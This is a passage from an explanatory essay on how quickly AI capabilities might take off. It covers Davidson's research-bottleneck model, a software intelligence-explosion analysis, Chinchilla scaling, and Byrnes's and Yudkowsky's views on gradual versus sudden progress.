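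0.1 × (10³² / 10⁷) / 10¹⁶ = 10⁸

or 100 million. If each does the work of one human researcher, they complete 4 million researcher-years in about two weeks. Davidson allows about a month.

This leaves out work that more researchers cannot speed up, such as long training runs and the construction of chip factories. Davidson represents these bottlenecks with a standard economic formula, which in a simple form is

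Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research output, A is the amount of work on tasks that AI can do, and H is the amount of work on all other tasks. The number ρ sets how well more of A can make up for a shortage of H, or the reverse. Davidson uses −0.5. If A rises a thousandfold while H stays the same, output rises only about 3.8-fold, and it can never rise more than fourfold, however large A gets. With ρ = 0, the same increase in A would raise output 32-fold. The fourfold limit rises as AI takes over more of the tasks in H.

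In Davidson's central scenario, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive work to being able to do all of it, and less than another year to far exceed human ability. Progress is continuous throughout, so a takeoff can fit the gradualist view and still seem sudden to most people living through it.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* considers the more extreme hypothesis that AI systems able to do all of AI research would set off a runaway loop. Whether they would depends on how quickly the research needed for each doubling of software efficiency grows. Suppose each doubling lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but the next doubling takes x times as much research. Each doubling then takes x/2 times as long as the one before. If x is 1.5 and the first doubling takes eight months, the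 next ones take 6, 4.5 and 3.4 months, and doublings would continue until they reached some physical limit, all within 32 months of the start. If x is 3, the next ones take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down.

Chinchilla is one doubling in such a series, so it cannot show whether x is above or below 2. It does show what some of the work would involve. The small isoFLOP experiments had a clear measure of success, and an automated researcher could run many of them at once, but the final test took as much compute as training Gopher.

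A commenter on Byrnes's post took the findings of Gundlach and colleagues as evidence for a slower takeoff. The commenter reasoned that if the largest gains from new methods appear only in bigger training runs, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips will run out of improvements fairly soon. Software alone would have a modest effect until laboratories built much more hardware. The Chinchilla rule fits the pattern of larger gains in bigger runs. But as the commenter acknowledged, the findings are about language models, and other kinds of AI might behave differently.

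### Efficient research and sudden takeoff

Davidson's model describes how current methods might develop and mostly leaves out the possibility of a new paradigm. Byrnes expects one, and the conclusion he draws from the history of language models doesn't fit the usual positions.

Byrnes describes two schools of thought about machine learning. The first is that when people try to do something, they very quickly get close to the greatest efficiency their data and hardware allow. The second is that there is always a large stock of undiscovered improvements, which together would raise efficiency by many orders of magnitude but take thousands of person-years to find. He loosely associates the first view with Christiano, who guessed in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given a large budget and all of 2017's technology except AI, could plausibly come close to the state of the art within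 three years.

Byrnes thinks language models support the first school. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the proper choice of its settings, better learning algorithms have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. Chinchilla corrected the one mistake in those settings that he thinks the field was slow to fix. He attributes much of the remaining progress to better data and cheaper hardware. Training a model to match GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 by early 2026, a 600-fold drop. He suggests the drop might combine sixfold cheaper hardware, fivefold better algorithms, 2.5-fold better use of the chips and eightfold better text. He calls these figures guesses, but they describe a steady accumulation in which no single change dominates.

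Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff, even though this sounds like an argument for a gradual one. If researchers quickly get the most out of any method, they will do the same with a new paradigm, so there would be no long period in which the new kind of AI is useful but mediocre. He also expects the new paradigm to need very little compute and no large body of human text, so the bottlenecks that slow research on language models would hardly apply. If the second school were right, the new paradigm would need years of improvement, and people would have time to notice.

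Evidence that the field rarely overlooks large efficiency gains therefore supports gradual progress only while the current paradigm lasts. Chinchilla complicates the argument slightly because researchers took 26 months to correct a basic setting, which is fast by the standards of most sciences but slow compared with the takeoff Byrnes has in mind.

Another commenter disputed his estimate, listing many newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including an optimiser said to double efficiency. The commenter also compared the Gopher models, which did not follow the Chinchilla rule, with Cerebras-GPT, a 2023 family of models that did. Gopher reached a given score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, with about a tenth of the compute. DeepMind's paper described no method that would obviously account for this. Byrnes replied that better text could explain it, since DeepMind's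 collection contained about 20 times as much text from books. Differences in data or skill that outsiders cannot see may matter more than the error in proportions that DeepMind corrected, and they are closer to what Yudkowsky meant by secrets.

Yudkowsky's argument has since come to depend less on whether progress is gradual or discontinuous. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, says that a sudden jump is fairly likely but that the book's argument requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. On this view, thresholds matter mainly because they leave less time to respond. The page compares waiting for clearer signs to watching early humans make fire and asking to be woken when they are halfway to the moon, which would be millions of years later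 and only two days before they arrived.
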